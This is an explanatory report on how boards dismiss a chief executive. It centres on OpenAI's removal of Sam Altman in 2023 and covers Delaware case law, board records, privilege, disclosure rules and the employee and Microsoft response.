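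Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could together have blocked a dismissal by all attending or all staying away, and 48 hours' notice would have given them time to arrange this. The three non-employee directors therefore needed a fourth director they could rely on, and Sutskever gave them the fourth vote.

The four directors who removed Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023 could not have done so at the start of that year, when the board had nine members and a majority required five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year and had not been replaced by November, which left six directors and made four votes enough. Ilya Sutskever has said he had been waiting for this change.

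Sutskever and the three non-employee directors signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November, the day before they told him. It could not have been an ordinary written consent of the board, which would have needed Altman's and Brockman's signatures too. But the bylaws allowed them to reach the same result in two steps:

1. As four of the six members, they could sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. This required no meeting and no advance notice.
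2. As the only remaining directors, they could then sign a unanimous board consent dismissing Altman as chief executive.

Delaware lets directors sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, so the four directors could have prepared both papers on the 16th and used them on the 17th. This is an inference from the bylaws and the date of the signatures, but it would explain how they acted so quickly without a meeting of all six.

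It would also explain why Brockman lost his seat even though the directors wanted him to stay as president. If he and Altman had remained on the board, the other four would have had to agree on every later decision the two opposed. With both gone, three votes out of four were a majority, so the three non-employee directors no longer needed Sutskever, who changed sides within three days. Brockman lost the chair along with his seat. The 2016 bylaws did not mention a chair and had the president preside over meetings, which is another sign that OpenAI's rules or habits had changed.

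Altman's lawyers could have challenged the first step, because under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation the nonprofit had no members, and a certificate overrides conflicting bylaws. If that wording was still in force in 2023, they could have argued that nobody could sign as a member. The directors' best reply would probably have been that OpenAI had long chosen its directors under the same bylaws, apparently without objection from Altman.

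### What notice Altman and Brockman had

Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel at about noon on 17 November. According to The Japan Times (2023), he expected to meet Sutskever and found the three non-employee directors there as well. Brockman, the board's chair, was not on the call. He wrote on X that he had not known about the meeting to dismiss Altman, which Fortune (2023) called unusual because a chair normally decides when and where the board meets. Sutskever told Brockman the news on a second call soon afterwards.

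It is unclear whether the noon call was a board meeting or only a conversation to tell Altman what the directors had already done. It is also unclear whether anyone gave 48 hours' notice of a meeting, or whether Altman objected when the call began. These details would have mattered in court. If the call was a special meeting, Altman may have waived his right to notice by taking part, but Brockman was absent and had not waived his. If the four had already acted by written consent, they did not have to give advance notice. They only had to promptly inform the members who had not signed, and the two calls may have satisfied that requirement.

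At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, witnesses said the board had followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman. Outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely problem, according to *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026). No court ruled on whether the vote was valid, and Altman had little reason to ask for a ruling once he had his job back.

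### Surprise and deception

Delaware judges distinguish between void and voidable acts. A void act was never valid, and accepting it cannot make it valid. A voidable act is valid until someone challenges it successfully, and a person who waits too long or behaves as if they accept it can lose the right to challenge it. Courts have disagreed about whether dismissing a chief executive by surprise is void or voidable.

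In *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), directors hid from their chief executive, Stearn, that they planned to dismiss him at a board meeting. If he had known, Stearn could have used his right to change who sat on the board to save his job. The Court of Chancery held that the dismissal was void. The Delaware Supreme Court vacated the decision a year later, so it was no longer a precedent, but other judges kept relying on it.

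In *Fogel v. U.S. Energy Systems* (2007), three directors agreed among themselves to dismiss Fogel, the chief executive and chair, and then told him of their decision. The court found that they had never dismissed him, because they had neither called a proper meeting nor held a vote. It added that even if their gathering had been a meeting, its decision would have been void, because they had hidden their plan from Fogel, who could have called a shareholders' meeting to replace them.

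The leading case is now *Klaassen v. Allegro*. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas software company, in 1984 and still held a majority of its votes in 2012. He sat on its five-member board with two directors who represented investors and two outsiders he had chosen. Revenue had fallen far below the company's forecasts, senior executives kept leaving, and the investors' directors complained that he could not give the board accurate information. *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Laster, 2013), the trial judge's opinion, describes how the other four directors spent three months discussing his removal as chief executive without telling him. One of them, Raymond Hood, agreed to take over the job.

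The four directors chose a regular meeting on 1 November and decided not to warn Klaassen. One director later said they did not want "an irate CEO with access to code, with access to cash" and with a chance to turn employees against the change. Hood needed the company's top lawyer and its finance chief there to carry out the dismissal, so he emailed Klaassen that they had to attend to discuss a different matter. Toward the end of the meeting, the directors asked Klaassen to step out, as they often did, and confirmed their decision in about 15 minutes. They told the lawyer and the finance chief to secure the bank accounts and intellectual property. Then they called Klaassen back and held the vote, with four in favour and Klaassen abstaining.

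Klaassen sued seven months later. He argued that the earlier cases entitled him to a warning, because as majority shareholder he could have changed the board before it met. Laster doubted this, because it would make such a chief executive what he called a "super director", but he did not have to decide the point. He ruled that Klaassen had waited too long to sue and had accepted his removal.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, Justice Jacobs (2014) wrote that directors need not give advance notice of a plan to dismiss the chief executive at a regular meeting. Klaassen's complaint about the false email rested on equity, the rules judges use to prevent unfair conduct that is otherwise lawful, so it could make the dismissal voidable at most. The court overruled *Koch*, *Fogel* and similar cases to the extent that they treated a board's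 act as void because it breached an equitable rule.

*OptimisCorp v. Waite* was about money rather than who held office. In 2012, directors of OptimisCorp, a physical therapy company, removed its founder and chief executive, Alan Morelli, without warning after he was accused of sexual harassment, which he denied. He held enough votes to regain control, and he and the company then sued the people he accused of plotting against him. The Court of Chancery rejected the claims after a trial in 2015, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2016. Because Morelli was already back in charge, the courts did not have to decide whether his removal had been void or voidable.

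Courts can also undo a dismissed chief executive's return to control if it was won by deception. Alex Bäcker had been dismissed as head of the software company QLess when a change on its board briefly gave him and his father a majority of two to one. They used it to put him back in control at what Reynolds (2021), in *Delaware high court agrees proof of director deception is enough to invalidate*, calls an "ambush" meeting. They broke no statute or bylaw, but the courts cancelled what they had done because Bäcker had actively deceived the third director.

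These rulings allow directors to keep their plans quiet but make lying about them risky. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO*, a law firm's note on the Klaassen case, advises boards to check whether their meeting is regular or special and to avoid deception in arranging it. Hood's email gained the directors almost nothing, since Klaassen would have attended anyway, and it gave him his best argument. They could have asked the lawyer and the finance chief to attend without giving a reason.

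Altman would have had a weaker claim of deception than Stearn or Fogel. He may have expected an ordinary conversation with Sutskever, but there is no public evidence that anyone lied to him about the call. He also had no power to replace the directors before they acted. With a warning, he could have lobbied them and perhaps won over Sutskever, but the courts in the older cases protected people who had a specific legal right to change the outcome.

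### Asking a court who holds office

A dismissed chief executive who thinks the vote was invalid can sue under section 225 of the Delaware Code, as can shareholders and directors. The Court of Chancery then decides who validly holds the office. It does not award damages in such a case, and it moves quickly because a company cannot function for long with two people claiming to run it. While the case is pending, the judge often issues a status quo order that limits what the people in charge may do without the other side's agreement.

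Klaassen filed his case on 5 June 2013, had a decision by 11 October and lost his appeal the following March. That is fast for a lawsuit, but OpenAI's directors reversed their decision in five days. Employees and investors may decide the outcome before a judge can hear the case at an AI company whose staff can leave for a competitor within a week.

Two defences can defeat a claim that depends on equity. Laches is unreasonable delay that harms the other side. Acquiescence means that someone who knew the facts behaved as if he accepted what had happened, leading others to rely on his acceptance. The Supreme Court decided Klaassen's case on acquiescence alone. After his removal, Klaassen had acted in ways that made sense only if Hood was the chief executive. He helped Hood learn the job, commented on Hood's employment contract, and negotiated to become a consultant himself. He also pointed out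 that Hood, as an employee, could no longer sit on the audit committee, and took a place on it himself.

A chief executive who wants to contest a dismissal should object in writing at once and reserve his rights before negotiating a new role. Directors should record whether he objects and how he behaves afterwards.

Equitable defences may not protect a board that broke its own notice rules. In *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant* (1998), a board deliberately gave one director no notice of a special meeting, then tried to ratify its decision a month later with him present. The court held that the decision was void and could not be ratified. In *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), another judge was more lenient. A nonprofit's board had met several times without notifying its executive director, the first time while he was in custody after an arrest. It approved its earlier decisions at a later meeting, with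 notice to him, and removed him at another, which he attended. He sued a year afterwards. The judge found the earlier acts voidable, because the board could lawfully have taken them with proper notice, and ruled that he had waited too long to sue.

Laster treated *Nevins* as the better guide for Klaassen's case, but a plain breach of a notice bylaw remains riskier than an unfair surprise. Directors who discover such a breach should send proper notice and vote again as soon as possible, deciding the matter afresh rather than only approving the old vote. Delaware legislators also created a statutory procedure for validating defective acts, partly because void acts had been so hard to repair.

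### What the meeting has to decide

The vote on the chief executive is only one of several decisions the board needs. The person it dismisses may have been the only one with authority to sign a large contract or approve a payment, and the directors may find it harder to assemble a quorum the next day. They should have a lawyer draft the following resolutions beforehand and pass them all at one meeting:

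- Dismiss the chief executive from each post by name, including posts at subsidiaries, and state when this takes effect. Allegro's resolution said that Klaassen would no longer be "an officer or employee", which left no doubt about whether he still had a job there.
- Appoint an interim chief executive who has already agreed to serve, starting at the same moment. If that person is a director, as Hood was, the others should make sure they have enough votes without him. Hood admitted at trial that he had a conflict of interest, and Klaassen accused the investors' directors of buying his vote with the job.
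- Withdraw the former chief executive's authority to sign for the company and give it to someone else. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws required the board, or someone it had empowered, to authorise every contract and cheque, so banks and major partners would need a copy of the new resolution. The board should also name one person who may speak for it in public.
- Instruct named staff to end the former chief executive's access to bank accounts, source code, internal messages and, at an AI developer, model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They should do this while he is in the meeting. If he remains a director, he still needs access to board papers.
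- Order everyone involved to preserve documents, including messages on the directors' own phones.
- Retain a law firm and state exactly who its client is. At Allegro, the firm's engagement letter named a special committee that the board had never created. The two sides later argued at trial about whom the firm had represented, and Klaassen felt that its lawyers had betrayed him. The judge had to work out from conflicting testimony that only the two outside directors had been its clients.

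## Recording and announcing the reasons

A valid vote removes a chief executive but does not explain the directors' reasons. Judges, regulators and later directors may look for those reasons in the decision record, meaning the minutes, the resolution and the supporting papers. Staff and major partners need to know enough to decide whether to keep working with the company. Everyone else has to rely on the public statement.

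| Document | What it should contain | Who may later obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | The evidence and its gaps, the chief executive's reply, the reasons and the vote | Regulators, opponents in a lawsuit and, on a valid demand, shareholders |
| Explanation to staff and major partners | The kind of conduct involved, what the decision does not concern, who is in charge and what happens next | Journalists, probably the same day, and opponents in a lawsuit |
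| Public statement | The decision, its date, a reason the board can support and the interim leader's name | Everyone |

Directors should record their reasons before drafting any announcement. *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (Strine, 2024) recommends drafting important corporate documents from approved minutes. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, now works at Wachtell Lipton, the firm Nvidia's directors hired. A board dismissing its chief executive will rarely have time to approve minutes before the announcement, but the directors can agree on a written list of reasons at the meeting and base their explanations to staff and the public on it. The board can then tell staff more than it tells the public without giving them a different reason. It also has to choose who will tell the chief executive and who will negotiate any separation agreement, two roles on a checklist by the law firm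 Skadden (2013).

### What goes into the record

A decision record for a dismissal should cover these items:

1. The question: each post the person would lose, and when.
2. The papers the directors saw, by title and date, with copies attached.
3. The evidence for each allegation, and what the directors still doubt.
4. The chief executive's reply, or the reason the board did not ask for one.
5. The alternatives to dismissal, and why the directors thought them inadequate.
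6. Conflicts of interest, and which directors left the room because of them.
7. Who gave legal or other professional advice, and on what subject.
8. The reasons for the decision.
9. Any dissent, with the director's name and main objection.
10. The vote, including abstentions and absences.

If a committee did some of the work, the record should also explain why the board created it. Skadden's *The Angel’s in the Details* (2022) recommends stating the purpose in board resolutions, whether it was to avoid a conflict of interest or to move faster with a smaller group.

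Another law firm, Dorsey (2005), advises boards to record the substance of questions and answers without attributing each remark to a person. That works well for discussion among directors, but the chief executive's reply needs a more careful record because it is evidence, and the board may later have to show exactly what he admitted or denied.

The company secretary or general counsel usually takes the minutes and often reports to the chief executive, so a director or an outside lawyer should take them when the board meets to discuss dismissing the chief executive. Few people should receive copies, since Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide* lists reducing unnecessary circulation among the aims of handling board papers.

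Directors who act by written consent need to record their reasons separately, because the consent only has to state the decision and there is no meeting to minute. OpenAI's four directors probably removed Sam Altman this way in November 2023. If they did, they needed a separate signed memorandum to show what they had considered.

### Thin minutes and over-full minutes

Delaware judges expect minutes to cover the factors that mattered to the decision and to refer to the papers the board used, but they do not expect a transcript. According to Strine, if a director testifies that a factor was important but the minutes do not mention it, a judge may infer that the board never considered it. He adds that shareholders may also get access to emails and texts that good minutes would have made unnecessary. In a 2023 case about the software company Zendesk, the court refused a request for such messages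 because the formal board papers already covered the main issues.

The minutes of Disney's board showed no real discussion of Michael Ovitz's contract, which helped persuade a judge in 2003 to let the shareholders' lawsuit against the directors continue. The directors eventually won, but first they went through what Strine calls four years of exhaustive discovery, as well as a long trial.

Minutes from an AI developer's ordinary board meetings may matter as much as the record of a dismissal. Shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a serious legal risk. Judges allowed such claims to proceed against the directors of Boeing and Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, partly because the minutes showed no board monitoring of aircraft or food safety. They dismissed a similar claim over General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which had killed people, because the company's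 records showed that directors had tried to monitor the risk. A board that dismisses its chief executive for misreporting safety tests will want its earlier minutes to show that it asked about those tests.

Late minutes are weak evidence too. Dorsey's *Best Practices for Corporate Minutes* (2009) recounts that Strine, then a trial judge, called the Netsmart Technologies board's practices "not confidence-inspiring" in a case about the company's sale. Strine now advises boards to approve minutes at the next meeting. Even that may be too late after a contested dismissal. Most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats within days, so any minutes they had left for a later meeting would have gone to their successors for approval.

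Minutes that include too much detail carry a different risk. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, warns that regulators and private plaintiffs may use minutes to build a case, and that courts may give them significant weight. A guess about the chief executive's motives or an angry remark can then become an exhibit. Minutes that name an employee who supplied evidence may also expose that person to retaliation if the chief executive returns.

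*Board minutes under the microscope*, by the law firm Kennedys, recommends neutral minutes that note the issues discussed, the categories of information considered and the fact that the board deliberated. This is probably too little for a dismissal over lost trust. A minute reading "The directors discussed concerns about candour" would not help a judge decide whether the directors had informed themselves. Strine's standard, that minutes should contain whatever was material to the decision, is a better guide here.

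### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets clients withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, made to get legal advice, from courts and the public. It does not cover the underlying facts. If a chief executive told directors that a model had passed a test, the directors cannot keep his statement secret by repeating it to a lawyer. An opponent in a lawsuit can still question them under oath about what he said, but not about what their lawyer thought of it.

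Courts typically treat minutes as ordinary business records, according to Kennedys, so a lawyer's attending the meeting or writing the minutes does not by itself make them privileged, though many directors assume it does. A company can redact the privileged parts before handing minutes over, according to Directors & Boards' *Board Minute Best Practices*. Redaction is easier if the minutes record only that counsel "provided legal advice on the chief executive's contract" and the advice is kept in a separate document. Business advice from a lawyer, such as a prediction of how investors will react, may not be privileged.

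Directors sometimes want to disclose legal advice to show that they acted carefully. If they rely on it in court, they will usually have to let the other side see the rest of the advice on that subject. They also may not control whether the advice is disclosed, because the privilege normally belongs to the company, and the US Supreme Court held in 1985 that control of it passes to new management. If directors dismiss a chief executive and then lose their own seats, their successors may decide whether anyone sees the advice they received. Directors should therefore assume that people who opposed the decision may one day read the whole file.

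### OpenAI's statement of 17 November 2023

OpenAI's directors gave their reasons for dismissing Altman in two sentences totalling 45 words, considerably fewer than they used to describe Mira Murati's qualifications as interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement added that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI".

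The statement contained a serious accusation, its consequence and a reference to a review, but no example or date. Readers could not tell whether Altman had misled the directors about safety, money or something else. The directors did not mention any reply from him because they had not asked for one. They also did not say who had carried out the review or promise an independent inquiry. They wrote that Greg Brockman "will be stepping down as chairman", although they had removed him.

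Readers quickly interpreted the announcement for themselves. Data Center Dynamics' *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, CEO accused of lying to the board* presented the phrase "not consistently candid" as an accusation of lying in its headline, though it noted that the board had disclosed no specifics. Within days, news reports had linked the dismissal to a supposed research breakthrough known as Q*.

### What the directors told people who asked for examples

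Ilya Sutskever defended the dismissal at a staff meeting the same day, saying the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Executives wanted to know what Altman had done. According to people on the executives' side who spoke to The Wall Street Journal that week, the directors consulted their lawyers and came back without specifics. They reportedly said Altman was so deft that they could not give a particular example.

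If that report is accurate, the answer was poor, because the directors had Sutskever's 52-page memo full of examples. Keach Hagey of the same newspaper offered a better explanation in 2025, reporting that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence.

Protecting a witness was a good reason to withhold Murati's screenshots, but a much weaker reason to withhold what the directors knew at first hand. For example, they could have told staff on the first day, without exposing anyone, about the complaints Helen Toner made public six months later, which concerned ChatGPT's release and the OpenAI Startup Fund.

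The day after the dismissal, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that it resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from "malfeasance" or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on television on 20 November that he had heard of no reason other than this breakdown. Emmett Shear, Murati's replacement, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In their letter that day, employees told the directors, "you have never provided any written evidence".

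### How an accurate statement failed to persuade

WilmerHale later concluded that the public post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", according to the summary that OpenAI published in place of a full report. The directors had therefore honestly described what they decided and why, but their opinion of Altman could still have been wrong. The summary contains no finding on whether he had been candid.

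Employees and investors wanted to know what Altman had done, whether it was serious enough to justify dismissing him and whether anyone had verified it. The directors answered none of these questions in the post, so accepting it meant trusting them. Most employees did not know the directors well, but they worked with Altman every day.

The sudden dismissal also suggested something like fraud or a safety disaster. Once Lightcap had ruled these out, the remaining complaint sounded too minor for such a drastic step. The directors could have avoided this by ruling out such causes themselves and explaining in the same message that Altman had repeatedly withheld information they needed to oversee the company.

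The phrase "deliberative review process" risked misleading readers. The directors had deliberated among themselves for weeks, so it was not false, but readers could easily take it to mean a full inquiry, which the board had not held. The board could have said more plainly that the directors had discussed their concerns and reviewed documents, and would now ask an outside firm to investigate.

Better wording might still have failed, because Altman was popular and his departure threatened a share sale, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, in which many employees hoped to sell. Some might also have found the ChatGPT example trivial. But with a few checkable facts, undecided employees would have had something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, and the interim chief executive would have had a case to defend.

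### What a board may be unable to say

Boards often keep quiet because they fear a defamation claim. In the United States, someone who sues for defamation must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact that harmed their reputation. A public figure must also show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Altman would have struggled to prove this against directors who sincerely believed what they wrote. The law also gives some protection to honest statements within a group that shares an interest, such as a company and its staff. Directors can lower the risk further by stating only what documents prove. "He told us on 3 May that the test was complete, and it was not" is safer and more informative than "he lied".

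A separation agreement can restrict both sides. The chief executive may accept a smaller payment or promise to help his successor, and in return the board may agree to a joint statement and promise not to criticise him. Directors should keep the right to answer regulators, testify, make legally required disclosures and correct false public claims. Staff may take an agreed silence as a sign that the allegations were weak.

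Witnesses need protection, but the board can often describe the chief executive's conduct without revealing who reported it. It should ask witnesses in advance what it may disclose.

The board also has good reason to say little while an inquiry is under way. Witnesses can adjust their accounts to fit any evidence the board publishes, and prosecutors may ask it to keep quiet. The board can still say that an inquiry exists, who is running it, what it covers and when its findings are expected.

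### Form 8-K, Item 5.02

Listed American companies use Form 8-K to report major events between their regular financial reports. Item 5.02 covers the departure and appointment of directors and senior officers. It applies to Nvidia and now to Anthropic, but not to OpenAI. The SEC set the filing deadline at four business days in 2004, after companies objected to its proposal of two.

When a chief executive resigns, retires or loses the job, paragraph (b) requires the company to report only the departure and its date, so the company often does not have to give a reason. According to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026), Nvidia filed its report the morning after Huang's resignation took effect and gave no reason.

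Staff guidance from the SEC (2017) answers several practical questions:

- The four days start when the company notifies the executive of the dismissal, even if his contract keeps him employed for longer.
- An officer's spoken notice of a decision to resign counts. Merely discussing a resignation does not.
- The company may wait to report a successor until it announces the appointment publicly, but it cannot delay reporting the departure.
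- Taking away an officer's duties counts as termination even if he keeps his title, so a board cannot quietly sideline a chief executive.
- If a finance chief hands over the job temporarily, the company must report the handover and, later, the return. The same reasoning would presumably cover a chief executive on leave.

The rules require more when the chief executive is also a director. Under paragraph (a), the company must describe the circumstances if a director resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, or is removed for cause. It must give the director a copy of what it files, let him write a letter saying whether he agrees with it, and publicly file that letter within two business days of receiving it.

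The SEC interprets "disagreement" broadly. Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 over how the chair handled a director suspected of leaking information. The SEC decided in 2007 that this was a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, so the company should have described it.

A company that volunteers a reason must not mislead investors, because the usual liability for false statements and misleading omissions applies to Form 8-K. Other filings may require more detail later. In 2023 the SEC found that McDonald's should have told shareholders that it had used its discretion in treating Steve Easterbrook's dismissal as without cause.

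These rules would not have forced OpenAI's directors to say more. If the company had been listed, it would have had until 24 November 2023, three days after Altman agreed to return, to report that he had lost the job, and it could have done so without explaining why. The directors disclosed more than paragraph (b) would have required, and sooner, but still did not persuade the staff.

### How often companies give a reason

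Researchers disagree about how often companies explain a departure, partly because they count different things. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures* examined Item 5.02 filings and found that 69% of those reporting a chief executive's departure in 2018 included no reason. Fewer than 1% of the filings on chief executives and chief financial officers from 2016 to 2018 described a dismissal for cause.

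exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) covers 2,705 departures from the 3,000 largest listed American companies between 2017 and 2025. This research firm found no reason in only 30.8% of announcements. It read the announcements for hints as well as explicit reasons, which probably explains much of the difference. It classed 20.4% as citing performance, for instance, but in most of those the company criticised the outgoing chief executive only indirectly. Another 19.4% described a planned succession.

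Only 44 of the departures, or 1.6%, involved alleged misconduct. In 14 of these, the company referred to its standards without saying what the chief executive had done. OpenAI's directors were therefore unusual in criticising Altman's conduct publicly, but not in leaving out the details.

Vague announcements may hide many dismissals. Starbucks announced in August 2024 that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down", then disclosed in a filing the next day that it had terminated him without cause. exechange scores chief executives' departures from 0 to 10 for signs of pressure and estimates that about 33% were forced. Researchers at Stanford and Yale used the same scoring system and found high scores for 29% of nearly 1,400 departures between 2017 and 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Reading between the lines when CEOs abruptly 'step down'*. Because the system is the same, their result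 does not independently confirm exechange's estimate. The system also adds a point when a company gives no clear reason, so it cannot show on its own that unexplained departures are usually dismissals.

### A worked example

Larkmoor is an invented AI developer with eight directors, including its chief executive, Marta Lind. She told the board that a new model had passed a safety test that it had in fact failed. The directors' record might read:

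> The board considered whether to dismiss Ms Lind as chief executive from today, 12 March. The directors had the testing team's report of 27 February, Ms Lind's slides of 3 March, the report's access log and notes of four interviews. Testers got past the model's safeguards in 14 of 200 attempts, and the company's limit is two. Ms Lind's slides listed the result as "passed". She had opened the report on 28 February, but the log does not show how much she read, and the directors cannot establish that she meant to mislead them. Ms Lind said she had relied on a summary from the head of product and overlooked the figures. The head of product denies giving her a summary. Outside counsel advised on directors' duties and Ms Lind's contract. The board relies on the chief executive's reports when it approves releases, and the directors can no longer rely on Ms Lind's, whether she was careless or dishonest.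 After a warning, they would still have to check all her safety reports. Leave would delay the decision without changing the facts she accepts. Mr Osei, who has invested with Ms Lind, left before the discussion, and Ms Lind left after replying. Neither voted. The other directors voted five to one for dismissal. Ms Tran dissented because she preferred leave until an outside investigator had tested the head of product's account.

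The board could then publish this 60-word statement:

> Larkmoor's board today dismissed Marta Lind as chief executive. On 3 March she told directors that a new model had passed a safety test, when in fact it had failed. She says she was mistaken. We have not released the model. The decision does not concern our finances. Paul Adeyemi is interim chief executive. We will publish an outside investigator's findings.

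The directors do not accuse Lind of lying, because they have not proved it. They include her explanation, which is fair to her and makes the statement harder to attack. They do not mention the head of product, because that person is a witness whose account Lind disputes. The board could also tell staff the test results and the company's limit, to show how far the model was from passing. It should promise to publish the findings only if it has already agreed to publish them even if they favour Lind.

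## Keeping the company running after a dismissal

A lawful vote decides who is chief executive, but it does not oblige anyone to work for the successor. Employees in California can usually resign without notice, and state law voids almost all agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Investors can hold back money they have not yet committed. The partner that supplies an AI developer's computing power may also be able to hire its whole team.

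OpenAI faced all of these risks in November 2023. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to use its technology commercially, so researchers who moved to Microsoft could have continued much of their work. Microsoft's 2019 investment also gave it an effective veto over some major decisions, including any merger, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit. The veto did not cover the choice of chief executive.

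### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Mira Murati on the night of Thursday 16 November that they were dismissing Sam Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. The next day she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". Neither he nor Nadella had known about the decision before her call.

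OpenAI published its announcement right after the noon call with Altman and held a staff meeting at two o'clock. The directors had announced that Greg Brockman would stay as president, but that evening he told employees, "based on today's news, i quit", according to Fortune. Scott's email to colleagues, which *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces in full, suggests that Brockman quit because he had never agreed to stay. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers also resigned that night.

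By Saturday, according to news reports, the directors were discussing Altman's return and had agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal. Investors were pressing for him to return. Microsoft's lawyers spent the day creating a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. They had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday.

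Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati was still interim chief executive, but she was working to bring Altman back. Field describes 78 text messages between Altman and Murati from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman asked whether Adam D'Angelo, a director, knew that Murati had rehired him, and she said yes. They also discussed when to send the board a letter from employees. Murati told Altman that the directors had explained to her "why you can't be ceo" and wanted someone else in place that night.

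That person was Emmett Shear. The board announced that it stood by its decision, and Murati told Nadella she was "not putting [her] name on this". Later that night, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and promised to remain committed to OpenAI. Some journalists reported the move as complete. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote on Monday that the two men "now work for Microsoft", but Altman was still negotiating his return to OpenAI.

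On Monday, employees sent their letter, warning that they might resign and join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati was the first signatory. People kept signing during the day, so the published counts differ. One common count is 745 of 770 employees, or 97%, while Field gives more than 750. Far fewer people actually resigned.

Ilya Sutskever also signed the employees' letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. The three non-employee directors still had a majority without him, but they had lost their only ally on the board who worked at OpenAI and could speak to its researchers as a colleague.

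On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's executives while Shear talked to the existing board. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

### What the share sale meant for employees

OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They depended on occasional tender offers, in which an investor buys existing shares from staff. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to lead one that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises Keach Hagey's book about Altman, nearly 800 employees, practically the entire staff, stood to profit from such sales.

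The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and Thrive went ahead with it only after Altman returned. Employees therefore had a financial reason to want him back, even if they had no opinion of his honesty.

Microsoft reduced the financial cost of leaving OpenAI. It estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity, meaning shares promised but not yet earned. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure of up to $29 billion, from Nadella's testimony. But a mass departure could still have made the OpenAI shares employees already owned nearly worthless, so most employees would probably have done better financially if Altman returned than if they all moved to Microsoft.

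### The merger discussion with Anthropic

While Altman's supporters organised, the directors looked for a replacement. Palazzolo reported that week in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that they had approached at least four people from outside the company: Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub; Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI; Shear; and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The approach to Amodei included a possible merger of the two companies.

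In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever gave the most detailed account of the proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He placed the discussion on Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday. He said Helen Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then spoke to Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, highlighted Sutskever's recollection that Anthropic had expressed "excitement". Sutskever said Anthropic had also raised practical obstacles, which he could not name, and that the talks ended very quickly.

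Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reports that Toner has denied his account. When she testified in 2026, however, she confirmed that the directors had considered Amodei for the job, which she called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. The two former directors therefore seem to disagree more about her part in the discussion than about whether it took place.

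Microsoft may have been one obstacle to a merger with Anthropic. A Microsoft executive testified that its approval rights still applied to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger in 2023. It may have wanted to, because Amazon and Google, two of its main competitors, had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's employees would have been another obstacle, because a merger under Anthropic's leadership so soon after Toner's paper would have looked to many of them like the real purpose of the dismissal.

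### Why the board gave way

Loyalty to Altman clearly motivated some employees. Pachocki and his colleagues resigned on Friday night, two days before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of researchers had promised Altman and Brockman they would leave too. But most employees signed the letter only after Microsoft had made leaving much safer, and Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates how many employees were loyal to him.

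The influence of money is harder to assess because both money and loyalty gave employees reason to sign the letter. The share sale and Microsoft's offer show how much employees had at stake, but not how much this affected their decisions. Sutskever, who had a large financial stake, testified that he was not worried at the time about losing it.

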